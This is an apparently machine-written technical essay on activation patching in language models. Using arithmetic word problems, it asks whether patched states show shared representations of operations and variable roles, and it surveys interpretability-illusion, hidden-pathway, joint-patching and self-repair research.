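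Patching from a problem with different operands would help to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the model fails on "5 + 3 =" and the experimenter copies activations from a word problem that calls for 8 + 2. If the model then answers 10, the neurons carried the answer or enough information to reconstruct it. If it answers 8, they carried something more general, such as the operation. Naganna and colleagues describe a condition with mismatched operands in their methods, but they report results only for matched operands and random neurons.

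Their finding that the formats share neurons doesn't depend on that missing result, and it makes it more plausible that an operation taken from one kind of prompt could feed the calculation in another. But on average, only 31% of the neurons were assigned exactly the same set of pattern types in all three formats, although the sets overlapped considerably. And none of the three formats used letters for unknown numbers.

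### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if a patch carries only the operation, the model may still represent that operation differently in the two kinds of problem. Opiełka and colleagues studied seven relations between words, such as antonyms, translation and past tense, in four Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation in one of three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, or multiple choice.

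A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that, when patched, most increase the probability of the right answer. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, whatever the format. Choosing these heads doesn't involve the answer.

For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Concept vectors were much more alike across formats, but they came from different attention heads. The top five heads for the two kinds of vector did not overlap in any of the four models, and in Llama 3.1 70B the top 50 had only one head in common.

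Patching within a single format might favour heads tied to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched between formats in Llama 3.1 70B, in all six directions. In each direction, the five most effective heads included between one and four of the top function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads. The evidence is weaker for patches into multiple-choice prompts, where the best head raised the probability of the right answer by only 1 or 2 percentage points, compared with 12 to 41 in the other four directions.

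A toy example shows how perpendicular vectors can do the same job. Suppose that later layers measure support for subtraction by adding two numbers in the state:

subtraction in a symbolic problem = (1, 0)

subtraction in a concrete problem = (0, 1)

support for subtraction = first number + second number

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, but each gives a support of 1. Copying the symbolic vector into the concrete run would therefore make the model subtract. Successful transfer shows that the later layers can use both states in the same way, which is weaker than showing that the states share one representation. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues go too far when they conclude from patching that the representations are "invariant to surface form and problem template". (A patched state may also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, which is a separate problem.)

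The results of Opiełka and colleagues concern word relations taught by examples, not arithmetic, so they don't show that subtraction works this way. But the question is easy to test. For each format, the experimenter can subtract the average state for addition from the average state for subtraction:

difference for symbolic problems = average for x - y stories - average for x + y stories

difference for concrete problems = average for 8 - 2 stories - average for 8 + 2 stories

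The averages for concrete problems should cover many pairs of numbers. A high cosine similarity between the two differences would support a shared representation. Noise lowers the similarity, so the experimenter should compare it with the similarity between two halves of the data from one format.

### Many functions fit the same results

If the patched model outputs 6 for 8 and 2, 5 for 9 and 4, and 6 for 7 and 1, the results suggest subtraction, though other functions also fit them.

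| Function | 8, 2 | 9, 4 | 7, 1 | 2, 8 | 60, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minus second | 6 | 5 | 6 | -6 | 40 |
| Larger minus smaller | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 40 |
| First minus second if neither number exceeds 50, otherwise 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | -6 | 5 |

Testing 2 and 8 rules out the second function, and testing 60 and 20 rules out the third, but other alternatives remain. The formula a - b + (a - 7)(a - 8)(a - 9) also matches the first three results, because the added product is zero when the first number is 7, 8 or 9. For 10 and 4, it gives 12 instead of 6. A similar formula can be written for any finite list of tests. Cheng and colleagues used numbers up to 50, so their patches could not distinguish subtraction from a function that differs from it only above 50.

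Saul Kripke used a similar example in 1982 to interpret Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57. The natural answer is 125. But their past sums also fit "quus", a function that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person's past makes "plus" mean addition rather than quus. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models and concludes that success on any finite test, including a test on unfamiliar data, does not establish that a model has learned the rule.

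One objection is that the argument applies equally to people, and we credit people with knowing how to add. Kripke's answer appeals to a community that corrects its members' mistakes. Barman and colleagues reply that a model under test has no such community, only a fixed set of answers. This contrast seems overstated, since developers also correct and retrain models.

An experimenter who patches a model still observes only a finite list of runs, so looking inside the model doesn't escape the problem. The network determines what it would output for 60 and 20, but the sceptic disputes whether a strange output there would be a mistake in subtraction or the correct result of some other rule. More patches can't settle that, though they can rule out particular alternatives that a network might plausibly have learned.

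Such alternatives do occur. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B a new sum after 32 examples of addition in base 8. In base 8, which has no digits 8 or 9, 25 + 16 is 43. For two-digit numbers whose last digits add up to less than 8, the answer looks the same as in ordinary addition, as in 60 + 16 = 76. The model correctly left the ordinary answer unchanged in 93% of these sums, but it made the full adjustment in only about 15% of the sums that needed one. Someone who tested only the first kind would have concluded that the model could add in base 8.

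Barman and colleagues separate forming a rule from applying it. They gave ten models GSM8K problems and asked for a general expression for each, such as (a - b - c) × d. The models then had to apply each expression they had written to a new story with the same structure and different numbers. Qwen3-32B formed the right expression for 191 of 214 problems. It solved 181 of the matching stories with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the hardest numbers. The decline could mean that the model was not fully treating the expression as a function, or that it made more arithmetic errors on harder numbers.

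A second experiment is more informative about procedures. Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step rule for adding two long numbers and asked for every intermediate state as well as the sum. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but recorded all the steps correctly for only 24 of those. So even when a prompt states the procedure, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model followed it. The models tested were open models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger ones may do much better, but their answers would need the same check.

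### Evidence for variables

Experiments on simpler rules give better evidence that a language model can use something like a variable. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3 70B sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. For example, after "cat dog cat" and "sun map sun", the model should continue "pen cup" with "pen". They chose the tokens at random so that the model couldn't rely on familiar word pairs. The model was right 95% of the time.

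Their main patch follows the same logic as the recombined answer in arithmetic. The recipient prompt is the one above. The source prompt is "dog cat cat", "map sun sun", "cup pen", which follows ABB and also leads to "pen". In both prompts, the first example ends with "cat" and the second with "sun", but those words play role A in the recipient and role B in the source. If the patch carries the role, the model should apply ABB to "pen cup" and answer "cup". Neither prompt leads to that answer by itself, so a copied answer can't explain it.

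A second patch keeps the rule the same and swaps the two words in the unfinished example, so it tests for the word itself and not its role. With the two patches, Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within an example and mark each one's role.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which role comes next.
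3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that fills this role in the unfinished example.

Removing the most important heads in any group quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Removing less important heads from the same layers did so only after almost all of them were gone.

The predicted role stands for a place in the pattern, which the model can fill with an arbitrary word from the prompt. A label for "subtract" would not need to do this, though the role could still be called a label because it has just two values, A and B. The equivalent in arithmetic would be a state that specifies "the amount Ann started with", which later layers use to find the number.

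The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still carry some information about the particular words. The symbolic induction heads largely coincide with the heads that produce function vectors (the two scores have a correlation of 0.82). Given what Opiełka and colleagues found about function vectors, a model might represent a role abstractly within one format but use a different vector for it in another. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different tasks.

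In a follow-up study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) show why we can't tell from accuracy whether a model uses roles. They trained models from scratch on similar sequences. At the third word of the example, in every layer, they subtracted the average state for role A and added the average for role B, or the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which this swap produces the answer the other rule would give.

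| Training data | Flip rate once the model was accurate |
|---|---|
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| Any token can play either role | 98% |
| Every token always plays the same role | Near 0% |

All these models did well on new sequences like those in training. But the models that had learned fixed roles for 100 tokens failed when a test reversed those roles, so they had relied on the tokens' identities. With longer training, models with small vocabularies also developed high flip rates. A low flip rate is not conclusive by itself, because the swap changes only one position and the model might store the role elsewhere.

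These results make the lack of variety in ordinary subtraction stories look like a more serious problem. If training problems nearly always mention the starting amount first, a model can do well without representing which one is the starting amount.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, come closer to arithmetic. They trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stands for a different element from one sequence to the next, so the model has to infer its meaning from the other equations in the prompt. The models became almost perfectly accurate and could handle algebraic systems absent from training. They relied on several mechanisms. One copies known answers, another identifies the element that leaves others unchanged (as 0 does in addition), and a third rules out impossible answers. So a transformer can learn to work with variables through a set of partial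 methods instead of one general procedure. These results don't show whether ordinary language models learn this from text.

### Tests that a label would fail

To show that a patch carries roles, an experimenter can keep the operation the same in both problems. Cheng and colleagues give a suitable problem from SVAMP: Paco has x salty and y sweet cookies, then eats z sweet ones and u salty ones. The question is how many salty ones remain, and the answer is x - u. The recipient could be "Ben had 9 red pens and 8 blue pens. He lost 5 blue pens and 2 red pens. How many blue pens were left?" The model should answer 8 - 5 = 3.

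Both problems call for subtraction, so a patch that carried only a label meaning "subtract" would leave the answer at 3. If the patched state also specifies which quantities to use, the answer should become 9 - 2 = 7. An answer of 9 would suggest that the patch carried only a pointer to the first quantity, which is possible because the source run is about to output "x".

A model is less likely to have a ready-made label for an unfamiliar operation. Ye and colleagues also studied "off-by-one addition", in which the prompt gives examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, so the correct answer to 3 + 3 is 7. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B was right 86% of the time. They identified six attention heads that carry the extra 1 and replaced their outputs with those from ordinary addition. The model then gave the ordinary sum in every case. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

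Ye and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to prompts that only required repeating a number. One head raised the score of the next number up, another lowered the score of the number itself, and a third raised the scores of all larger digits. Together, the outputs of nine heads (the original six and three weaker ones) amounted to "add 1". The heads therefore carried an operation that the model had inferred from the original prompt and that also worked in a different task. But adding 1 is a familiar operation, and these tests used single digits, so the model may have selected a shift it already knew and attached it to addition.

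The source prompt could also define a less familiar rule, such as "a star b means twice a minus b". Patching a state from "x star y" into Ben's problem should then give 2 × 8 - 2 = 14, which none of the four basic operations gives for 8 and 2. The recipient prompt should not contain the definition. Otherwise, the patched state might carry only the word "star", and the later layers could look up its meaning in the recipient prompt.

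Nested expressions test composition. For example, the donor prompt could be "Ann has x stickers and gives y to each of z friends", whose answer is x - (y × z), and the recipient prompt could call for 10 + 2 + 3 = 15.

| What the patch carries | Answer |
|---|---|
| "Subtract, multiply", applied from left to right | (10 - 2) × 3 = 24 |
| "Multiply, subtract", applied from left to right | 10 × 2 - 3 = 17 |
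| The grouped expression | 10 - (2 × 3) = 4 |

Only the grouped expression gives 4. The test needs a model that can solve such problems without written reasoning, which excludes Llama-3 8B. Some early evidence suggests that models represent the order of operations in expressions written with digits. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports a probe that identified precedence perfectly in LLaMA 3.2-3B. It also gives several examples in which swapping part of an internal vector changed the model's top answer. These results do not show that patching can move a nested plan from a story with letters to one with numbers.

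The most demanding test would patch the operation and the roles separately. In Ben's problem about pens, for example, one source could supply addition and another could supply the role "red pens". *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* gives some reason to think this is possible, since pairs that differ in their operations and pairs that differ in their numbers show effects at different layers. But those pairs test when the numbers arrive, not which role each number has in the story.

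| | Roles for blue pens | Roles for red pens |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 8 - 5 = 3 (no patch) | 9 - 2 = 7 |
| Addition | 8 + 5 = 13 | 9 + 2 = 11 |

A label for the operation could produce 13 but not 7 or 11. To get 11, the experimenter would have to combine two patches. They could not both replace the whole residual stream at the last position, because the second would overwrite the first. They would have to target smaller parts of the model, such as the separate groups of heads that Yang and colleagues found for roles and words.

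## Whether the patched run still uses the model's ordinary mechanism

Even a patch that passes all these tests puts the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. After the experimenter copies the last-position state from Ann's run into Ben's run at layer 14, that position holds what the model computed from a story about x and y, while the earlier positions still hold Ben's 8 and 2. In the next layers, attention uses queries computed from Ann's story to retrieve information about Ben's numbers, then adds it to a state that would otherwise have led the model to predict "x".

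The answer 6 could depend on that mixture. Suppose that a unit in a later layer computes

activity = max(0, L + N - 1.5)

where L is 1 if the last position carries the letter format, N is 1 if attention has brought in numbers, and both are otherwise 0. The unit is silent in Ann's run (L = 1, N = 0) and in Ben's (L = 0, N = 1), but its activity is 0.5 in the patched run. If it happens to favour subtraction, the model may answer 6 by a route that it never uses for an ordinary word problem. A multiplication source would expose a unit this simple, because the unit would favour subtraction there too. It would not expose a unit that also depended on the source's operation.

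Cheng and colleagues use the recombined answers as evidence of how the model normally solves word problems, so their argument assumes that the patched run works much like an ordinary one.

### A direction that opens its own route

The debate about such routes began with patches that change only part of a state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches along a single direction v, a vector of length 1:

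patched state = recipient's state + (source's component along v - recipient's component along v) × v

Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was in the recipient run. Their toy network has three hidden units and simply outputs its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Only the third carries the input's value to the output. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the recipient's hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect the same output if the direction normally carried the input, but here the change went through the dormant unit.

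Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". They trained a direction in the MLP block of layer 8 to transfer information about which name came first. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's average lead for the right name, whereas replacing all the block's activations increased the lead by 8%. After they dropped the part of the direction that could not affect the block's output, the patch removed only 13.5%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which suggests that training the direction had created a route that was not there before.

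Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's natural states usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so even a good explanation can have a disconnected part. They apply the same test to the toy network's third unit, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. When they remove the patch's disconnected part, the patch changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

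That figure depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in the original test, the patch gives the full output of 5. The direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also gives the full output when rescaled, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the reply's broader point. The case in GPT-2 Small also rests on other evidence, since the full block had no helpful effect and random weights worked too.

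Wu and colleagues also point out that the trained MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only about 4% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Both groups had much more success in the residual stream at the last position after layer 8, where a trained direction changed the preference in 70% to 75% of cases. Makelov and colleagues explain that this location is safer because every update to the last position passes through its residual stream, so nothing computed earlier at that position can bypass the patch.

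### Replacing everything at one position

The patch from Ann's problem replaces the whole state, so it cannot separate the disconnected and dormant parts of a vector. In the toy network, it would copy (5, 0, 5), and the third unit would produce the output of 5 as usual. The patch also involves no training, so no route is selected just because it has a large effect.

Training the part of a state to be patched can inflate its effect considerably. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines why patching a learned part of a state often changes the answer more than patching the whole state. In one example, replacing the whole state changes it by (1, 0), and the answer's score has a gradient of (1, 1), so the score rises by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between these two vectors raises the score by 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate, which the change of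 input did not change. The perpendicular part lowers the score by 0.207. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

In a test with film reviews, patching along a direction trained in the last state of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The training method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the predicted answer, and its usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models.

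Anyone who trains an "operation direction" for word problems should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole-state patch, the reason would still be ambiguous. The difference could come from the training objective, or the direction could have left out the letter format, which pulls the answer towards "x".

Replacing the whole state at one position still leaves it mismatched with the states at other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at two layers of Pythia-410m, replacing the states at a review's adjective and verb had about 120% of the effect of replacing the entire input. The run that mixed two inputs therefore produced a more extreme output than either input would alone. Only one of the seven models they tested this way showed such an excess, but the word-problem patch creates the same kind of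 mismatch.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, showed that interventions often move a model away from its natural states. They measured this for three common methods, including adding an average difference between two classes. Such departures are harmless if later layers ignore them. For example, if a weight matrix W gives Wv = 0 for some change v, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activation h does not affect that calculation. A departure is potentially harmful, which they call "pernicious", if it activates a hidden pathway that is inactive on natural inputs.

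They give the example of a small network with three hidden units that answers "A" whenever any of them is active. The first two respond to natural A inputs, and the third is silent for all natural inputs. Adding the average difference between A and B to one of the B inputs makes the network answer "A", as intended, but only the third unit is active. The same could happen if an experimenter added the average difference between subtraction and addition states to Ben's run, even with a multiplier of 1.

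Ann's complete state is natural on its own, because it comes from an ordinary run. Any departure from the model's ordinary mechanism appears when later layers combine that state with Ben's numbers.

Whether a departure does harm also depends on the claim being tested. The route doesn't matter if the claim is only that Ann's state can make the model subtract 2 from 8. But a route that exists only in patched runs would refute the claim that a letter problem and a number problem feed the same subtraction mechanism. Grant and colleagues also describe departures that seem harmless in one context but change the answer in another, so success with two-sentence stories would not guarantee success with longer ones. They could reduce the distance from natural states by training the intervention further, but they note that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways.

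### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit had a threshold slightly above the highest input it received on any benchmark prompt, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed its input past that threshold. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

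Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, with the pathways switched on and off. If an intervention gave the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. They then tested whether various warning scores could pick out these cases from the other successes.

Liu and Chen report each warning score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. One warning score is the distance between the patched state and the model's natural states. Two versions of it, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance from the local pattern of natural states, never had an AUROC above 0.62. On the "he" or "she" task, their AUROCs were always below 0.5, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than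 the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger change.

A third distance, Mahalanobis distance, adjusts for how much natural states vary in each direction. Its AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes a check of this kind, which flags patched states beyond a distance of 2 and labels them pernicious if they also have a sizeable effect. Given Liu and Chen's results, this label is at most a reason to examine the patched state more closely.

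These distances would be even less informative for Ann's state. It is ordinary compared with states from other letter problems, but it will look unusual compared with states from number problems, whether or not the difference affects how the model subtracts.

### Clamping what happens after the patch

Liu and Chen's own test looks at the layers after the patch. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and sort the runs by their answer.
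2. For each answer, record the natural range of every MLP neuron at the last position in the later layers. The range excludes the lowest and highest 0.1% of values.
3. Run the model with the patch, and note its answer and by how much that answer leads the alternative.
4. Repeat the patched run, but move any neuron that leaves its natural range for that answer back to the nearest limit. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the one before.
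5. Measure how much of the lead disappears, and divide it by the typical lead in ordinary runs.

If clamping reduces the patched answer's lead from 7 to 1 and the typical lead is 6, the score is (7 - 1)/6 = 1. A high score means the answer depended on activity outside the natural range. A change that has no effect on later layers scores 0.

The table shows the range of AUROC values across models and tasks. Some planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their natural range, while others kept every neuron within its range but produced unusual combinations of activations.

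| Warning score | Neurons leave their range | Every neuron stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Clamping | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Clamping after moving activity towards similar natural runs | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

The results in the first column are good partly because those pathways produce exactly what clamping detects. The second column is the harder test. Basic clamping reached 0.94 in one case, but no more than 0.70 in the three larger models. The last method did better on most in-range pathways but was no better than guessing for Qwen2.5-7B on "he" or "she".

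Liu and Chen also applied clamping to the unmodified models. None of the successful whole-state patches relied on out-of-range activity for more than a typical lead, in any model or task. With the other standard interventions in GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successes did. But when they trained directions in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the model's main signal, about 30% of the successes on "is" or "are" exceeded that threshold. That result is based on about 150 successes, and without planted pathways they cannot confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

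In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when neurons left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within them. The zero for whole-state patches is therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that move neurons out of their ranges, but almost no evidence against pathways that keep them within range. The test also ignores attention and all positions except the last. The paired prompts in these tasks differed in one variable, a much smaller mismatch than patching the state from a problem with letters into a problem with numbers.

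Arithmetic has an advantage over tasks with only two possible answers, where any push in the right direction can look like success. An accidental pathway in a word problem would have to produce the correct difference for each pair of numbers, such as 6 for 8 and 2, or 7 for 12 and 5. A pathway seems unlikely to do this by itself. A more plausible one would activate the model's usual subtraction neurons in an unusual way, so that only the choice of operation bypassed the ordinary mechanism.

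For Ben's problem, the natural ranges could come from concrete subtraction problems with the answer 6. The experimenter would clamp the patched run to those ranges and check whether 6 keeps its lead over 10. The experimenter could also compare the neurons that raise 6 in the patched run with those that raise it for "Ben has 8 stickers and gives away 2". If the two sets are largely the same, the runs probably share the calculation, though not necessarily the steps before it.

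### Changing the operation and the operands together

Patching only one site at a time is also a problem when an explanation has two parts. Kadu and colleagues show that two explanations can predict the same results for every single-site patch but different results when both sites change.

In Llama-3 8B, the first site could be the last-position state after layer 14, which supposedly holds the operation. The second could be the attention output at layers 15 and 16, which supposedly brings in the numbers. If later layers apply the operation to whatever numbers arrive, the answers should be:

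| | Attention output for 8 and 2 | Attention output for 12 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition state | 10 | 17 |
| Subtraction state | 6 | 7 |

Changing only the state lowers the answer from 10 to 6, and changing only the attention output raises it from 10 to 17. If these effects were fixed and additive, changing both would give 10 - 4 + 7 = 13. The first three cells fit this rule as well as they fit real subtraction, so only the fourth cell, where both are changed, distinguishes the two.

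The usual patch does not properly fill even the lower-left cell, because attention recalculates its output using queries from Ann's state after the experimenter inserts it. Ann's subtraction state might make attention bring in the 2 as -2, which the later layers would then add as usual. The answer would be 6, but the later layers would not be applying a stored operation. To test this, the experimenter can insert Ann's state while holding the attention output at its value from Ben's unpatched run. The answer should still be 6 if the later layers apply the operation, but 10 if the change depended on attention.

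Joint patching sets both sites at once. Kadu and colleagues combine four runs in what they call the transport contrast:

contrast = Y(both changed) - Y(state changed) - Y(attention changed) + Y(neither changed)

Y is a score such as the logit of 7 minus the logit of 13, and the experimenter holds the attention output fixed in the second run. Suppose Y is -1 with neither site changed, 0 with either one changed, and 8 with both changed. The contrast is 8 - 0 - 0 - 1 = 7. If the two effects added, Y would be 1 with both sites changed, and the contrast would be 0.

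The contrast is zero when the effect of one site does not depend on the other. If an operation applies to different operands, the contrast should be nonzero, because subtraction should favour 6 with one pair of numbers and 7 with the other. A contrast near zero would therefore be evidence against such an operation.

Kadu and colleagues measured how well the two designs could reveal such interactions in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Patching one site at a time always had some sensitivity to the kinds of interaction they considered. But in 171 runs, joint patching made the interaction predicted by the connection between the sites more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square. These figures describe how well an experiment could detect an interaction, not how strong the interactions were.

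They then calculated the contrast for two groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. With the later head's output held fixed, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. The change was larger in some individual cases, and a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise. So single-site results can carry over well, but this was one task in a small model. Nobody appears to have run the four-point test on word problems.

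Joint patching makes the run even less natural because it forces the attention output as well as the last-position state. It is therefore best to start with a concrete subtraction source and use Ann's state once the four runs behave as expected.

### When the patch does nothing

Ann's state may still contain subtraction even if Ben's answer stays at 10. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists three general reasons a patch can fail: the copied value may not fit the new context, other circuits may do the same job, or the information may be spread beyond the patched activation.

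In a word problem, the letter story's attention queries may not match Ben's numbers. Ben's operation, addition, may also still be encoded at another position, such as the final word of the question, and attention in later layers can restore it from that position.

Later components can also reduce the effect of an intervention. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another partly compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same for individual attention heads in several models, and describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

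Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account, in which the compensating parts do not switch on in response to damage. They are counterweights that oppose the main signal all the time, so they oppose it less when it weakens. The researchers tested this on true-or-false questions in four models, including the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B. They changed the signal in one or two important neurons by small steps and measured the contribution of other parts:

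contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the signal

Of the 81 later parts examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, making them counterweights. The 81 parts were chosen for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Suppose that addition contributes 6 to the lead of the answer 10 in Ben's problem, and a counterweight contributes -2, for a lead of 4. A patch that halves the addition signal also halves the counterweight, leaving a lead of 3 - 1 = 2. The lead falls by only 2, although the direct contribution of addition falls by 3. This effect could make a moderately successful patch look weak, but it is less likely to hide a complete change of operation.

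*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) notes that when patching a single layer has no effect, the processing may be spread across the network, or the experiment may have missed a state in one place. Patching a wider span may show which is true. For word problems, the span should include other positions, such as the whole question, because adding earlier layers at the last position makes no difference.

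A null result therefore needs a positive control at the same layer and position. The patch from a concrete 9 - 4 problem, suggested earlier as a benchmark for effect size, can also serve as this control.

| Patch from 9 - 4 | Patch from x - y | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 6 | Gives 6 | Later layers can use the operation from both formats |
| Gives 6 | Leaves 10 | The place and method work, so the letter state probably lacks a usable operation there |
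| Leaves 10 | Leaves 10 | No conclusion about the letter problem |
| Leaves 10 | Gives 6 | Check the code and prompts, then look for an effect of the letter format |

If the model solves both source problems, the second row is evidence against a shared representation at that layer. The operation could still be present in letter problems but reach the last position at a different layer, so the experimenter should compare the two sources at every plausible layer before concluding that the model lacks the operation in letter problems.

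The positive control should also fail wherever theory predicts that it must. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, patches in one model, StableLM-2 1.6B, seemed to restore the full effect at every layer, even the earliest, because a bug in the code inserted a nearly finished state each time.
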